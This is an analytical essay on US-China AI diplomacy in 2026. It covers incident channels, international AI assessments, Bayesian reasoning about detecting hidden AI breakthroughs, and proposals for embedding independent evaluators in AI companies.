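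An incident channel could reduce misperception even without a common assessment. If a Chinese company's AI agent accidentally broke into an American hospital's computers, Beijing could tell Washington within hours, before anyone there concluded that it was an attack. The Americans would still have to decide whether to believe the message. The channel would also cover only what had already gone wrong, while much of the fear in Washington and Beijing is about what the other side might soon be able to do.

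Bessent described a more ambitious agenda in a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. No senior American official in this account had stated an aim closer to that of a common assessment. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again, extending them to data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power.

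Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should never carry out major military actions on its own. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account was vaguer. Xi told Trump that they should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control", according to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

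The table separates what the governments have promised from what they are known to have done.

| Subject | Announcement | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Official dialogue | Both governments, in May and September | Officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, and the presidents did so in Shenzhen |
| Incident channel | Both governments, in September | Bessent spoke on 10 November of an agreement to establish it, not of a working channel |
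| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent, on 10 November | Press accounts of the Shenzhen summit do not describe one |
| Human control of military AI | Bessent, on 20 November | No written text, and no explanation of how it would work |
| Joint guardrails | Trump, on 20 November | No content or timetable |

KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) concluded that the trip had produced more agreements to keep talking than concrete changes. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. Still, the September commitments are more than the two countries had a year earlier, when they had no official channel on AI.

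The new AI dialogue is vulnerable because it has developed alongside the trade negotiations. The same Treasury Secretary has spoken for the United States on both, and the presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also had tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing was threatening to retaliate for the November chip controls. If the trade talks collapse, the AI talks could easily collapse too.

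The two countries' armed forces have a sturdier arrangement, a long-standing agreement on safety at sea. Officers met under it in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in the week of the Shenzhen summit. They reviewed how well each side had followed the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and chose their topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Godek and Elmgren propose a similar forum for AI in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and each side gets something useful. Both navies also usually know when two ships have nearly collided, an advantage that AI officials lack.

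### Why would a government refuse?

Distrust of the UN, the simplest explanation for the American refusals, doesn't fully account for them. It fits the vote in February, but Washington also declined to sign the Safety Report, which independent scientists wrote outside the UN. And in August 2025, under the same president, the United States let the General Assembly create the panel by consensus, objecting only when it came to appointing the members.

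Distrust of the people on a panel can matter as much as distrust of the institution. Ukraine supported the UN panel but abstained in the vote because it objected to one of the 40 members, Russia's nominee. It said the nominee had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. American officials could raise similar objections to scientists from Chinese state institutes, and Chinese officials could object to anyone who works for an American AI company.

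A better explanation for both American refusals is that the administration expects people to use the findings to argue for regulation. Lovelace spoke of attempts to "regulate or stifle" AI, although the panel has no power to do either, and Trump used almost the same words nine months later. The panel's co-chairs have tried to meet this concern by not recommending policies, because they thought recommendations would politicise their evidence. That may not be enough, because if scientists find that AI can help amateurs make biological weapons, readers will ask what governments mean to do about it. The administration has also kept its own oversight voluntary, so it has an interest in avoiding an authoritative finding that voluntary measures are inadequate. This explanation is partly guesswork, because nobody in the administration has said why it refused to sign the Safety Report.

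China has more to fear from exposure than the United States does. Fearon's argument about private information suggests that a weaker state may want to hide how weak it is, or which of its strengths are real. Chips are the obvious example. On 20 November Bessent said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own, and that its industry was "probably many years behind". The Commerce Department could use an independent count of China's chips to judge whether its controls were working and which gaps to close next. While Washington is tightening those controls, Beijing has good reason to keep the figure uncertain, even if disclosing it would calm some American fears.

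Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua scholar, writes that nuclear and other strategic capabilities are so sensitive that the two countries are unlikely to be open about them soon. He adds that neither has much confidence in ways of verifying the other's claims. He recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as loss of control and AI's unreliable answers. That would be sensible diplomacy, but it would leave out much of what each government fears about the other.

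The stronger side also has secrets to protect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. It later lifted the restriction on Fable 5, but in July it was still limiting the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. To test the best American models, an international team would have needed an export licence as well as the company's consent. Washington can hardly ask China to open its laboratories on terms it will not accept for American ones.

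Governments may also not want a rival's threat measured precisely, because the threat is useful to them at home. Xiao argues that treating China purely as a rival "may generate domestic political consensus" in Washington but sacrifices cooperation on shared dangers. She works for a university in Beijing and has reason to blame the American side, but American officials do use the rivalry in this way. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", and urged communities to accept data centres, arguing that someone abroad would otherwise build them. Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

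An accurate report would do little to weaken this argument for speed. Trump already says that the United States is ahead "by a lot", and most of the published tests also put it ahead. Officials can call for more speed without believing that China is winning, since they can say that a lead needs defending. Qian found that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, which suggests the same. A common assessment could change American policy only if officials first decided how large a lead would let them slow down.

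Chinese leaders also use the rivalry for their own purposes, though they rarely call it a race. Xi presents China as the country that shares AI while others hoard it, and American export controls make that story more convincing. A report that found American and Chinese companies equally secretive about their best work would be awkward for him. Neither government has shown any sign of relying on an assessment that contradicts what it tells its public.

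### Would a smaller or unofficial assessment do better?

An assessment that Washington and Beijing arranged between themselves would avoid the quarrel over the UN, and no third country could use it to write rules for American companies. It would suit Trump's preference for dealing directly with Xi, but it might suit Beijing less well. China has told the developing world that AI should belong to everyone, and a private report for two superpowers would contradict that. Sun insists that cooperation with Washington is not an attempt to create a "G2", in which the two countries run the world together. Beijing could reduce the embarrassment by publishing the results, but then both sides would negotiate the wording.

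MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep negotiation out of the official talks. Experts from the two governments would meet regularly to describe how each country tests models for a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks and help with weapons. The two sides would not trade concessions, and export controls, open models and Chinese access to American systems would stay off the agenda. Others hope for more, including Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander cite. He wants agreements that would place some limits on China's development of AI. If Beijing suspected that the technical talks served this aim, it would have less reason to be frank in them.

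Singer also proposes to begin with testing. He argues that 2026 is a better time for this than 2024 because Chinese institutes now take extreme risks more seriously. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's test results for such risks resembled his company's, which suggests that experts in the two countries can reach similar conclusions separately. Singer would still withhold some information, such as the methods testers use to extract sensitive data from a model and the specialist knowledge, in fields like biology, that developers feed into their models.

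Those limits are reasonable, and the two governments could still do useful work within them. If they told each other how they test for hacking ability, each could interpret the other's published scores with more confidence. They would not have to agree on a ranking, sign a report or reveal an unreleased model. But exchanging methods would only prepare them for a common assessment, because two governments can use the same test and still disagree about what each is hiding.

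Unofficial dialogues have lasted longer than the official ones. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security. Diplomats call this a Track 2 dialogue because the participants are scholars, former officials and retired officers who do not speak for their governments. It continued through a change of president in Washington and the failure of the Geneva channel. A separate Track 1.5 dialogue brings serving Chinese officials together with American participants, including the Asia Society. It held its third meeting in Beijing in August 2026, with AI and trade on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

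The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have published three reports on AI terminology. This work matters because a common assessment needs terms that mean the same thing in English and Chinese, and the September announcements show what happens without them. Most of the reasons for refusing an official report also don't apply to the dialogue, because its members can't regulate anyone, they have no UN mandate, and either government can ignore what they write without breaking a promise.

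For the same reason, their work can't show one government what the other has accepted. If a Tsinghua scholar agreed in writing that Chinese models were eight months behind, officials in Washington would not know whether anyone in the Chinese leadership thought so too. The scholars also have no right to test unreleased models or see company records, so they depend on much the same evidence as the Safety Report's writers. An American academic can probably contradict the White House in public more safely than a Chinese academic can contradict the Communist Party, so American officials will give less weight to what Chinese scholars say.

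Unofficial experts could still draft a text for governments to take up later, such as a definition of an AI incident for the new channel or a list of claims about the two countries' programmes that experts on both sides consider false. Officials could then use the draft without admitting where it came from. Scholars at Fudan University similarly thought the May summit mattered less for resolving disputes than for developing a shared understanding of "bottom lines" and keeping the conversation going.

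Both governments would probably accept an exchange of testing methods and a list of shared dangers, since officials or state institutes on each side have already proposed something similar. Neither is likely to endorse a regular comparison of their capabilities while Washington is using export controls to widen its lead and Beijing is trying to catch up. American and Chinese analysts could still use an unofficial comparison privately, but then neither side could be sure that the other had read the same one.

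## Could a common assessment calm fears of a hidden breakthrough?

A common assessment could calm fears of a hidden breakthrough if its authors searched so thoroughly that finding nothing was reassuring. It could also calm them by showing that large jumps in capability are rare, or that a rival with a secret lead could not use it to dominate others. Experts who work from public sources can do little to search for a breakthrough because they can't see unreleased models. They can say more about how often jumps happen and how much a lead matters, but signs that AI is speeding up its own development gave less reason for reassurance on both points during 2026.

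### What is an all-clear worth?

The value of an all-clear depends mostly on the chance that an assessment would report a breakthrough if one existed, called the detection probability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how much this chance matters. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a government will act, perhaps through sabotage or a crash programme of its own, if it thinks the chance that its rival has a hidden breakthrough is above 20 per cent. It currently puts the chance at 25 per cent. An international panel investigates and reports that it found nothing. The panel has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, meaning that it reports a breakthrough in 5 out of every 100 cases where there is none.

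Suppose 10,000 governments are in this position, and a real breakthrough exists in 2,500 cases. If the detection probability is 90 per cent, the panel misses 250 breakthroughs and correctly gives an all-clear in 7,125 of the other 7,500 cases. Only 250 of its 7,375 all-clears are wrong, or about 3 per cent, so the government can stand down. If the detection probability is 10 per cent, the panel misses 2,250 breakthroughs, and 24 per cent of its all-clears are wrong. An all-clear then tells the government almost nothing, because the chance of a breakthrough was 25 per cent before the assessment, and the government still acts.

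In general, if *p* is the government's starting belief, *d* the detection probability and *f* the false-alarm rate, its belief after an all-clear is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

With these numbers, an all-clear from the panel brings the government's belief below 20 per cent as long as the detection probability is above about 29 per cent, so the panel doesn't have to be nearly perfect.

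That assumes the government trusts the panel. It may suspect that its rival has captured the panel, which would then give an all-clear whatever the truth. The table shows the government's belief after an all-clear for different levels of detection and suspicion.

| Detection probability | No suspicion of capture | 50% chance of capture | 80% chance of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.0% | 24.5% | 24.8% |
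| 50% | 14.9% | 20.4% | 23.3% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 15.8% | 21.6% |

A government that thinks the panel is 80 per cent likely to have been captured still acts, even though an honest panel would catch nine breakthroughs in ten. If it puts the chance of capture at 50 per cent, the same panel can reassure it, but a panel that would catch only five in ten narrowly fails to. Better detection therefore makes up for only a limited amount of distrust.

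Repeating a weak assessment helps less than one might hope. Six all-clears from panels that each had a 10 per cent chance of detecting a hidden breakthrough would lower the government's belief that one exists to just under 20 per cent. That figure assumes the panels' chances of detection are independent, but panels that read the same publications will tend to miss the same things.

### What would today's assessments miss?

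The largest gap is unreleased models. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in the spring of 2026, and in October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released at all. Neither international report could have described these models before their developers did.

The gap may be growing. The United Nations panel noted that leading developers had begun to restrict deployment of models that exceed their own risk thresholds. Those are often the models a rival government would most want to know about.

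Anthropic and OpenAI also had reasons to announce their breakthroughs. A company may want to warn people about a model, attract customers or take credit for a proof, but a military laboratory may have none of these motives. The breakthroughs companies have announced are therefore a poor guide to how easily outsiders would learn of one its owner wanted to hide.

Public silence can be useful evidence about what a released model can do. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated AI research (METR, 2026). METR would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the claim partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating a key area of research. Opus 4.6 had many users, so somebody would probably have noticed. Outsiders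 cannot observe a secret model, so they would expect silence whether or not it could automate research.

An international panel could estimate its detection probability by listing the large advances that later became public and counting how many its earlier reports had identified. Nobody has done this for the Safety Report or the UN panel, but a detection probability much above 10 per cent is hard to believe for an unreleased model or a secret training method. With a detection probability of 10 per cent, the government in the worked example would put the chance of a hidden breakthrough at about 24 per cent after an all-clear.

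### What can outsiders see of a secret project?

A very large project is harder to hide than a small one. Satellites can spot a new data centre, and customs records and electricity companies may reveal the chips and power it needs. Outsiders also have time to look, because training a leading model can take three months or more, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their group includes Bengio, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic.

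Observers can see a data centre without knowing what the chips inside are doing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on the final training of its models, while most of the rest went on experiments. In principle, a company with that budget could give up some of its experiments and train several secret models without buying more chips.

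A new training method may leave no physical trace, because a laboratory that finds one can get more from the same buildings, chips and electricity.

Even so, outside evidence might reassure a government if enough of its fear was about a huge secret project. Suppose the government sees a 25 per cent chance of a hidden breakthrough, with 10 points coming from fear of a hidden data centre and 15 from fear of a new method. If outsiders would spot nine in ten such data centres and none of the new methods, they would have a 36 per cent chance of detecting a breakthrough if there was one. If they found nothing, the government's estimate would fall to about 18 per cent, just low enough to stop it from acting. If fear of a data centre accounted for fewer than about 8 of the 25 points, finding nothing would not lower the estimate enough.

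Researchers' silence can also hint at a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. An observatory could similarly watch for AI researchers who disappear from journals and conferences. The signal would be weaker today because leading AI companies already keep much of their work to themselves.

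### Have sudden jumps been common?

If large jumps almost never happened, a government should be less worried before anyone starts searching. In the example, it wouldn't take much evidence to make the difference, because lowering the government's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough from 25 per cent to 20 only means lowering the odds from 1:3 to 1:4.

Broad measures show fast but fairly regular progress. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year, which is close to the rate since April 2024. A new model is often only slightly better than the last. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7.

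METR's time horizons show a similar pattern over several years, with extraordinary growth but no single year that stands out. According to the summary in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026), the best models in 2022 could do tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. That rose to about 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025, an eight- to tenfold increase each year.

This record also suggests that companies haven't kept very large leads secret for long. They usually release their best work eventually, so a company that had secretly got two years ahead would cause a large jump in the index when it released that work. But a state programme might never release anything, in which case it would never affect the trend.

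An average can also hide a jump in one skill, such as the jump in hacking ability that AISI saw with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A defence ministry would care more about such a jump than about a smooth overall index.

Analysts may also be slow to notice when a trend speeds up. When METR first published its time horizons in March 2025, it noted that progress might have accelerated in 2024. But the forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that METR had only six data points for this. METR's figures did not clearly show the faster rate until it revised its tasks in January 2026.

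AI systems now help to build their successors, which is the most serious reason to doubt that future progress will resemble past progress. Chan and colleagues call progress so far "rapid but largely steady", but warn that it could give way to an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less. Better AI would do better research, which would produce still better AI. If software improvements alone could drive this, it would not require new data centres, so a government watching for construction might get no warning.

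Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close this is. They asked when progress would keep accelerating even if a company hired no more people and bought no more chips. The answer depends on three quantities multiplied together:

- how much better methods get for a given increase in research effort, which they put at about 1, because both had been roughly tripling each year;
- how much one extra point on Epoch AI's index raises research effort, which is the unknown;
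- how much better methods raise the index, which they put at about 6.5.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is more than 1, so the unknown quantity must be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimated it from reports by Anthropic's engineers that Claude made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained about 16 points. That works out at 9 per cent per point, below the threshold. Passing the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

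They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which makes the result more reassuring. But they also think the effect is strengthening, and several of their inputs are rough guesses. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and 5 per cent of research in other fields led to runaway growth within six years.

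Researchers with inside access disagreed about how much AI progress had already sped up. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded on 5 November that progress there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. On a similar measure, OpenAI found that its own progress had sped up only slightly. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI contributing much less to real research than test scores suggest, and complains that Anthropic has not released comparable data.

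By late November, an honest panel could have told governments that large jumps had been rare, but it could not have promised that they would stay rare.

### Would a secret lead be decisive?

A government has less to fear from a hidden breakthrough if its rival can't use it to win outright. Chan and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it could. Even a superhuman AI might have to wait for laboratory experiments, specialised materials and factories. Other countries could catch up as the technology spread, and some advances might help defenders more than attackers. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by about four months, which suggests that capabilities have spread quickly so far.

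A lead that AI itself created might also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the work that are easiest for it until the other parts limit further progress. Suppose a developer spends half its computing on one process and half on another, and AI can improve only the first. Even if the first process no longer needed any computing, the developer would still need half as much as before. A rival a few months behind might catch up while the leader was stuck.

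A small lead becomes more dangerous if progress speeds up a lot. If both countries were progressing ten times as fast as they are today, an eight-month lead would be worth 80 months of progress at today's pace, or almost seven years. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace could rise tenfold within about 18 months of full automation, if historical estimates of the returns to research held and nothing else got in the way, but they stress that those estimates rest on limited data. They also warn that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, particularly in cyberspace, and that rivals who expected this might attack first.

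A ministry that fears a decisive attack wants to know whether an AI system could find its submarines or shut down the computers that control its missiles. Neither existing panel could tell it, because the UN panel can't study military uses and the Safety Report's panel has no access to secret weapons or defences. A government would probably get more reassurance from testing and strengthening its own systems than from reading a shared report. If it knew that it could still retaliate after the worst attack it could imagine, it would not need to know exactly how good its rival's models were.

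### What access would raise the detection probability?

Outsiders would have a much better chance of finding a hidden breakthrough if they worked inside the companies. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed embedding independent evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Anthropic has since said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, according to Mother Jones.

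For METR's Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read the reasoning the models wrote before answering. METR (2025) had planned to combine its findings about each company into public assessments of the whole industry. An international panel could use the same approach to report that American companies had no model far more capable than the public ones, without revealing which company had the best model.

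Embedded evaluators can report only on the places that let them in. Suppose officials in Beijing think that a hidden American breakthrough would have a 70 per cent chance of being at a company with embedded evaluators and a 30 per cent chance of being at a smaller company or in a secret government project. If the evaluators would catch 90 per cent of breakthroughs where they work and none elsewhere, they would have a 63 per cent chance of detecting it. Officials who initially put the chance of a hidden breakthrough at 25 per cent would lower it after an all-clear to about 11 per cent if they trusted the evaluators completely, or to about 19 per cent if they thought there was an even chance that Washington controlled the evaluators.

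A government could also move the work out of the assessors' sight. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers what would happen if the US government took over development of the most powerful systems. If Beijing thought Washington had started such a project, the assessors' access to Anthropic and OpenAI would reassure it much less.

Washington would learn nothing about secret Chinese models from the present arrangements. The four companies in METR's report were all American, as are Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which METR's *Featured Research* page lists as examples of companies that have provided access. No Chinese company has announced an equivalent arrangement with evaluators whom American officials would trust.

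The European Union can legally demand access to both American and Chinese companies if they offer their models in Europe. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models or appoint independent experts to test them, and fine companies. But these powers may not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own research. Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover such internal use or don't specify what companies must report about it.

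In September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for external auditors. The accord is voluntary, and auditors usually check a company's controls rather than look for capabilities it is hiding. Chan and colleagues suggest stronger forms of oversight from other industries, such as the government inspectors who work permanently at American nuclear power stations. These inspectors answer to a regulator, so the company can't dismiss them.

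Other researchers are looking for ways to verify agreements without relying so heavily on trust. Chan and colleagues cite *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), in which Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods. These include security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor chips from outside, and programmes to protect and reward whistleblowers. A state hiding a project would have to defeat several of them at once. However, much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined opponent, and the study is about projects that use thousands of advanced chips. If a few researchers had tried a new AI technique on a small cluster, a whistleblower could be the only way to find out.

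Companies could also publish simple measures that are hard to fake. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI released figures in November 2026 on improvements in its models' perplexity and proposed perplexity as a shared measure of the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. For a meaningful comparison, companies would have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data. The measure would also miss a breakthrough in later training, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an increasingly important source of improvement.

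### Who would see the findings, and could a rival trust them?

Companies are least willing to publish the findings that would most reassure a rival. METR's researchers saw the evidence behind their November estimate, but Anthropic redacted the most important parts before publication. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the information was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research. A reader in Beijing therefore has to trust both METR's judgement and Anthropic's choice of what to remove.

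To protect its independence, METR accepts no money from AI companies. It also disclosed that one co-author had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. Under its updated rules, that person would now have to withdraw. METR still depends on the companies for access, and it acknowledges that some of its staff have close friends there. METR's safeguards might satisfy an American investor, but a Chinese intelligence officer would worry about whether Washington would let an American organisation announce that an American company had made a breakthrough of military importance.

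A confidential annex could help if people the rival trusted were allowed to read it. METR has already tried some of the necessary procedures. It gave each company in the Frontier Risk Report a private report. METR says the companies could decide which confidential evidence it published but had no editorial control. When it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, METR read five passages missing from the public version and tried to mark each conclusion that depended on confidential evidence, so that readers could at least see which conclusions they had to take on trust.

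An annex for rival governments would need stricter rules. The two governments could agree in advance on a few questions, such as whether any internal model scores more than 15 points (about a year's progress) above the best released model on an agreed index. Evaluators would publicly answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" and put their evidence in the annex. A small group of scientists from countries that both governments accepted, perhaps including Singapore, would read the annex on the company's premises without taking copies. They would then disclose only whether the evidence supported the public answers.

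With this arrangement, a rival would get a checked answer without learning how the leading model worked. It would also ease fears that Washington controlled the evaluators, because Washington would have to corrupt the foreign reviewers too. But even a one-word answer reveals some information, and the reviewers would become obvious targets for spies. Evaluators would also need the option to answer "cannot tell", because otherwise those who had seen only half of a company's work would have to give an all-clear they didn't believe.

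By Schelling's reasoning, a government with nothing to hide should want to take part. If one government accepted and the other refused, the refusal would look suspicious, but it would be weak evidence of a hidden breakthrough. A government may also refuse because it wants to protect trade secrets or hide how far behind it is. And no annex could stop a government that had already decided to act, as the inspectors in Iraq found.

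### Could the assessment itself raise the alarm?

METR's November report shows that a careful assessment can frighten people. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days later, revised the group's forecasts of when an AI system would be so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose earlier forecast had been the soonest, had given this an even chance of happening before 2029. Now the whole group expected it in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

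Their reaction seems stronger than the evidence alone justified. METR had said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi also thought the new forecasts went too far, though he agreed with the direction of the change. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he asked why people had needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. They probably trusted METR more, which is also why governments would want a panel like it.

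Whether an assessment would do more harm than good depends on how frightened the government was beforehand. In the worked example, the government initially put the chance of a hidden breakthrough at 25 per cent, so without an assessment it would act every time. With a trusted panel and 90 per cent detection, it would act only after an alarm, in about 26 cases out of 100. The rival would have a breakthrough in 22 or 23 of those cases. The assessment would therefore prevent nearly all needless action.

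A calmer government, which initially put the chance of a hidden breakthrough at 15 per cent, would not attack without an assessment. The same panel would raise an alarm in about 18 cases out of 100, and about four of those alarms would be false. Each alarm, true or false, would raise the government's estimate to about 76 per cent. Since this government would not otherwise attack, the assessment could only make an attack more likely. The objection is therefore strongest when relations are good and weakest when a government is already close to attacking.

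Suspecting that a rival controls the panel doesn't protect a government from a false alarm either. A panel that the rival controlled would never raise an alarm, so a government that heard one would conclude that the panel was honest. Suspicion therefore leads a government to discount only the panel's reassurances.

The panel could reduce the danger by asking a second team to check any alarm before telling the governments. If the two teams made their mistakes independently, the false-alarm rate would fall from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, while the chance of detecting a real breakthrough would fall only from 90 per cent to 81 per cent. For the calmer government, false alarms would drop from about 4 cases in 100 to about 1 in 500. After an all-clear, the more frightened government would still put the chance of a hidden breakthrough at only about 6 per cent.

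A true alarm is harder to deal with, because it might provoke an attack on a programme that really is ahead. The panel could first give the leading government a short time to explain, perhaps over the new incident channel, what it had built and what limits it would accept. Companies and governments would also have less reason to start secret projects if they expected evaluators to find them.

Publishing more of the evidence might also prevent some of the panic. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was among those most alarmed in November, called for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". A sceptic complained that METR's report was missing too much. OpenAI published more data than Anthropic had allowed METR to publish, and its findings gave the sceptics some support.
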